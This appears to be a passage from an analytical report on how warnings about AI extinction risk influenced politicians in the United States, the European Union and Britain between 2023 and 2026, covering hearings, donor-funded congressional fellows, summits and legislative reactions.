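At the White House on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News quoted Yudkowsky's line from Time about everyone on Earth dying and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed and remarked on his delivery, then talked about the administration's existing work on AI.

Two months later, reporters asked her about the extinction statement. This time she answered seriously, saying that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be dealt with first. Comparing her two answers is better than comparing a press briefing with a private talk with Hinton, because the same person was answering a question about the same danger. But it still doesn't isolate the effect of who gave the warning, since Doocy was known for provocative questions, and between the two briefings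 the White House had invited the heads of four AI companies to discuss safety.

On 16 May, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest nightmare. Altman accepted the change of subject and talked about employment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman still had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then gave the answer about "significant harm" that the Telegraph put in a headline.

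In this exchange, a senator quoted Altman's own words about extinction to him, and Altman did not pursue the point. That fits poorly with the idea that company heads persuaded Congress to worry about extinction. Several senators also said that Congress had waited too long to regulate social media, a reason to act on AI that did not depend on anything Yudkowsky or Hinton had said.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate majority leader, then held nine private forums on AI between September and December. The first brought in Musk, Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and other company heads, along with researchers and trade unionists. The eighth, in December, was about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Malo Bourgon, the head of the institute founded by Yudkowsky, who had been treated as a joke in the White House briefing room in March.

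Films also played a part, though the evidence is anecdotal. When Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had recently watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI and found plenty more to worry about.

### The fellows in Congress

Donors had been trying to influence Washington since before ChatGPT was released. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million to pay for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology specialists in government. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023, reported that the three senators Schumer relied on for AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow in their office. The fellow in Senator Blumenthal's office had come directly from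 OpenAI. American law allows non-profits to pay the salaries of such fellows, but Tim Stretton, who works for a group that monitors government, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested in Anthropic.

The funders rejected the charge. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, and Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to charity. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the fellowship would consider people who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said it did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview.

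The article gives much stronger evidence that the fellows had access to politicians than that they persuaded them. One of the three senators' offices said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI. Blumenthal's spokesman would not say whether the senator's fellow was working on a plan to license AI companies. Without Horizon, the offices would probably have taken fellows from older programmes or relied more on lobbyists, since Congress has very few technical staff of its own.

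That licensing plan, for example, is hard to trace to a single source. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the think tank RAND, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients not to post it publicly online. RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month to study AI risk, but said the money did not affect its recommendations. Altman proposed licensing to Blumenthal's subcommittee four weeks after Alstott's email. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published their own licensing framework in September. They could have got the idea from Alstott's memo, from Altman, from a fellow, or from the way governments already license medicines and nuclear plants.

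Mitt Romney, then a Republican senator, was unusual in naming a source for his concern. He said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", though "underscored" suggests that he was already afraid.

The programme has grown since. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counts nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its clearest examples concern limits on selling advanced chips to China, which people can support without expecting extinction, and it quotes a source saying that some fellows doubt the apocalyptic arguments. It also reports that Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, claimed more direct influence in October 2023, when he told colleagues that RAND's work had informed a major executive action due the following week.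 Think tank leaders have an interest in telling staff that their work matters, but Biden's order did appear on schedule.

A Fortune newsletter, *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), also exaggerated Politico's story. It described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", a phrase Politico had not used, and its summary left out both Horizon and the funders' denials.

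Donor-funded staff were the first to bring the argument to Washington. Company heads were the first to get a public hearing, and the famous scientists came later. The public was already uneasy, but it was not asking senators to require AI licences.

### One sentence in Strasbourg

On 13 September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole extinction statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. She attributed it to hundreds of leading developers, academics and experts. The argument's route to her is clear, because whoever drafted her speech used the exact wording that scientists and company heads had signed three and a half months earlier.

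The sentence's effect is much less clear. The Commission had proposed its AI law in April 2021, with rules mainly for uses such as hiring, policing and credit. After ChatGPT's release, the Parliament added duties for companies that build general-purpose models, and it adopted that version in June 2023. The final law includes extra duties for the most powerful models, but negotiations over them were well under way before von der Leyen spoke. In the same speech, she proposed an international panel of experts on AI and offered European start-ups time on public supercomputers to train their own models. She would be unlikely to make that offer if she expected AI to end humanity, so she probably used the statement to show that she took the subject seriously.

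### Whether extinction crowded out other problems

Many researchers who work on AI's present harms thought that politicians would now neglect those harms. Deborah Raji, of the University of California, Berkeley, who attended Schumer's first forum, feared that lawmakers would overlook bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who co-wrote the White House's 2022 plan for an AI bill of rights, told Politico, "We get one shot and then Congress is going to stop paying attention."

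American policy in 2023 does not support this. Biden's executive order covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in software, called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, workers' rights, election interference and the labelling of AI content. Only one of Schumer's nine forums was about doomsday scenarios. Bills are easy to introduce, and most of these did not pass, but in 2025 Congress did pass a law against fake sexual images.

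Researchers on present harms also kept their audience and funding. Google searches for people such as Buolamwini and Meredith Whittaker mostly held steady or rose after the warnings of spring 2023. In a simple statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with slightly less interest in copyright and slightly more in the Algorithmic Justice League, and most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the League a three-year grant of $1.33 million, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

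These figures rest on the assumption that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely. More importantly, they cover members of the public searching Google and foundations awarding grants, who are not the people Venkatasubramanian was worried about. A minister's diary would be better evidence, as would a comparison with what campaigners on present harms would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

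The critics have a better case in Britain. Of the four discussions of risk at Bletchley Park, three concerned subjects close to existential risk, and one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said this was deliberate, because other bodies were already dealing with the remaining problems. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* reports that two months before the summit, ministers dismissed eight experts who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms. Clifford assured a committee of the UK Parliament that the government saw bias and discrimination as dimensions of safety, but only one of the summit's four risk discussions had covered such subjects. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, seemed to agree with the critics. Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip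 the balance* reports that she demanded action on "the full spectrum" of risks in a speech in London the week of the summit.

The journal Nature told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. Price replied that anyone governing AI will have to deal with both, so ignoring either would be like working with one hand tied. He is right that the subjects are compatible in principle, but a civil servant with room for four discussions still has to choose what to include.

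Later events suggest that the people worried about extinction and those worried about discrimination were both competing with a third camp, which opposed regulation. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that existential risk "often eclipsed" material harms in policy fights, and also describes how quickly the agreement on rules collapsed. In 15 months, Altman went from calling regulation essential to lobbying against a minor safety provision. At the Paris summit in early 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that regulation would slow innovation, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the declaration. Politicians lost interest in extinction and discrimination at about the same time, so their attention was not simply moving from one to the other.

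### Cruz and Sanders

Politicians reacted much faster in 2026. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days of Coxon's resignation post, the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, was working on legislation to pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. The following week, the Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen said that "we need to pump the brakes", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

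Some of these critics of AI agree on almost nothing else. In October 2025, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama and Joe Biden, both signed a Future of Life Institute statement that called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it. Elliott names Bannon and Sanders as the leading opponents of AI on the American right and left. Sanders leads a campaign against data centres, and Bannon attacks AI companies as a populist. Because they can back a pause for different reasons, the breadth of the alliance is a poor measure of how many politicians expect extinction.

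American politicians are plainly following voters on data centres. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, had both welcomed the industry, but they moved to pause or restrict construction in the summer of 2026, after public opinion turned against data centres.

The evidence on extinction is much weaker. Cruz spoke before any pollster could have measured the effect of Coxon's post. In 2025 he had championed a ten-year bar on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Conservatives were no more worried about extinction in 2026 than in 2023, so he was probably not following his own supporters. Sanders had more to gain, because liberals had become more worried. But so few voters ranked AI among their leading issues that a senator could still ignore the subject with little political risk.

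### British MPs and the prime minister

British MPs heard the argument from a campaign group well before Coxon. ControlAI, the donor-funded group behind the sponsored videos, began offering private briefings to MPs and peers in late 2024. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. ControlAI also gives members of the public a tool for writing to their MP. An MP who receives many of these messages may conclude that voters in general care about the issue, when the group has found the few who do and supplied the form. This is ordinary politics, but it makes it harder to tell whether MPs are following voters or experts.

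Pressure grew after Coxon's post. By 12 September, more than 70 parliamentarians were urging the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards (IBTimes UK, *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI*, 2026). A few days later, Parliament invited Coxon to give evidence (Koopman, *Former Anthropic researcher behind 'AI could kill us' warning*, 2026). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more cautious and responded to the warnings of extinction mainly by calling for better defences (Ahmed, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*, 2026).

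Burnham went further on 30 November, telling a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Two days later, Narayan suggested that he too was worried about human extinction, according to Lynch's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* (2026). The sequence suggests that the minister was following the prime minister's lead.

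Burnham took his argument from experts. He relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, and the previous weekend he had phoned Amodei and Hassabis, two of the three men who met Sunak in 2023. His example was a recent cyberattack on the department that pays pensions and benefits, which he believed AI had assisted. The combination of company heads and an alarming event was similar to that of three years earlier.

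In 2023, scientists needed an open letter or a famous resignation to get a prime minister's attention, but by 2026 some of them worked for the prime minister. The change came through the institute, which grew out of Hogarth's taskforce and still employs many AI researchers. BusinessCloud reports that its former technology chief, Jade Leung, co-founded a research centre on governing AI and worked at OpenAI before joining the institute, and later succeeded Clifford as the prime minister's AI adviser.

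They also gave Burnham a more careful version of the argument than most retellings contain. In the passage he read to MPs, quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute wrote that it remained "highly uncertain" whether AI would outpace control. Burnham's office left those words out of its press release.

Burnham had also noticed public attention to AI, telling the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly it had grown as an issue since he took office in July. Earlier that year, however, Elliott had found the British backlash against technology companies muted, with no campaigner as prominent as Sanders or Bannon. Burnham's wording came from the institute, though voters may have made it safer for him to speak.
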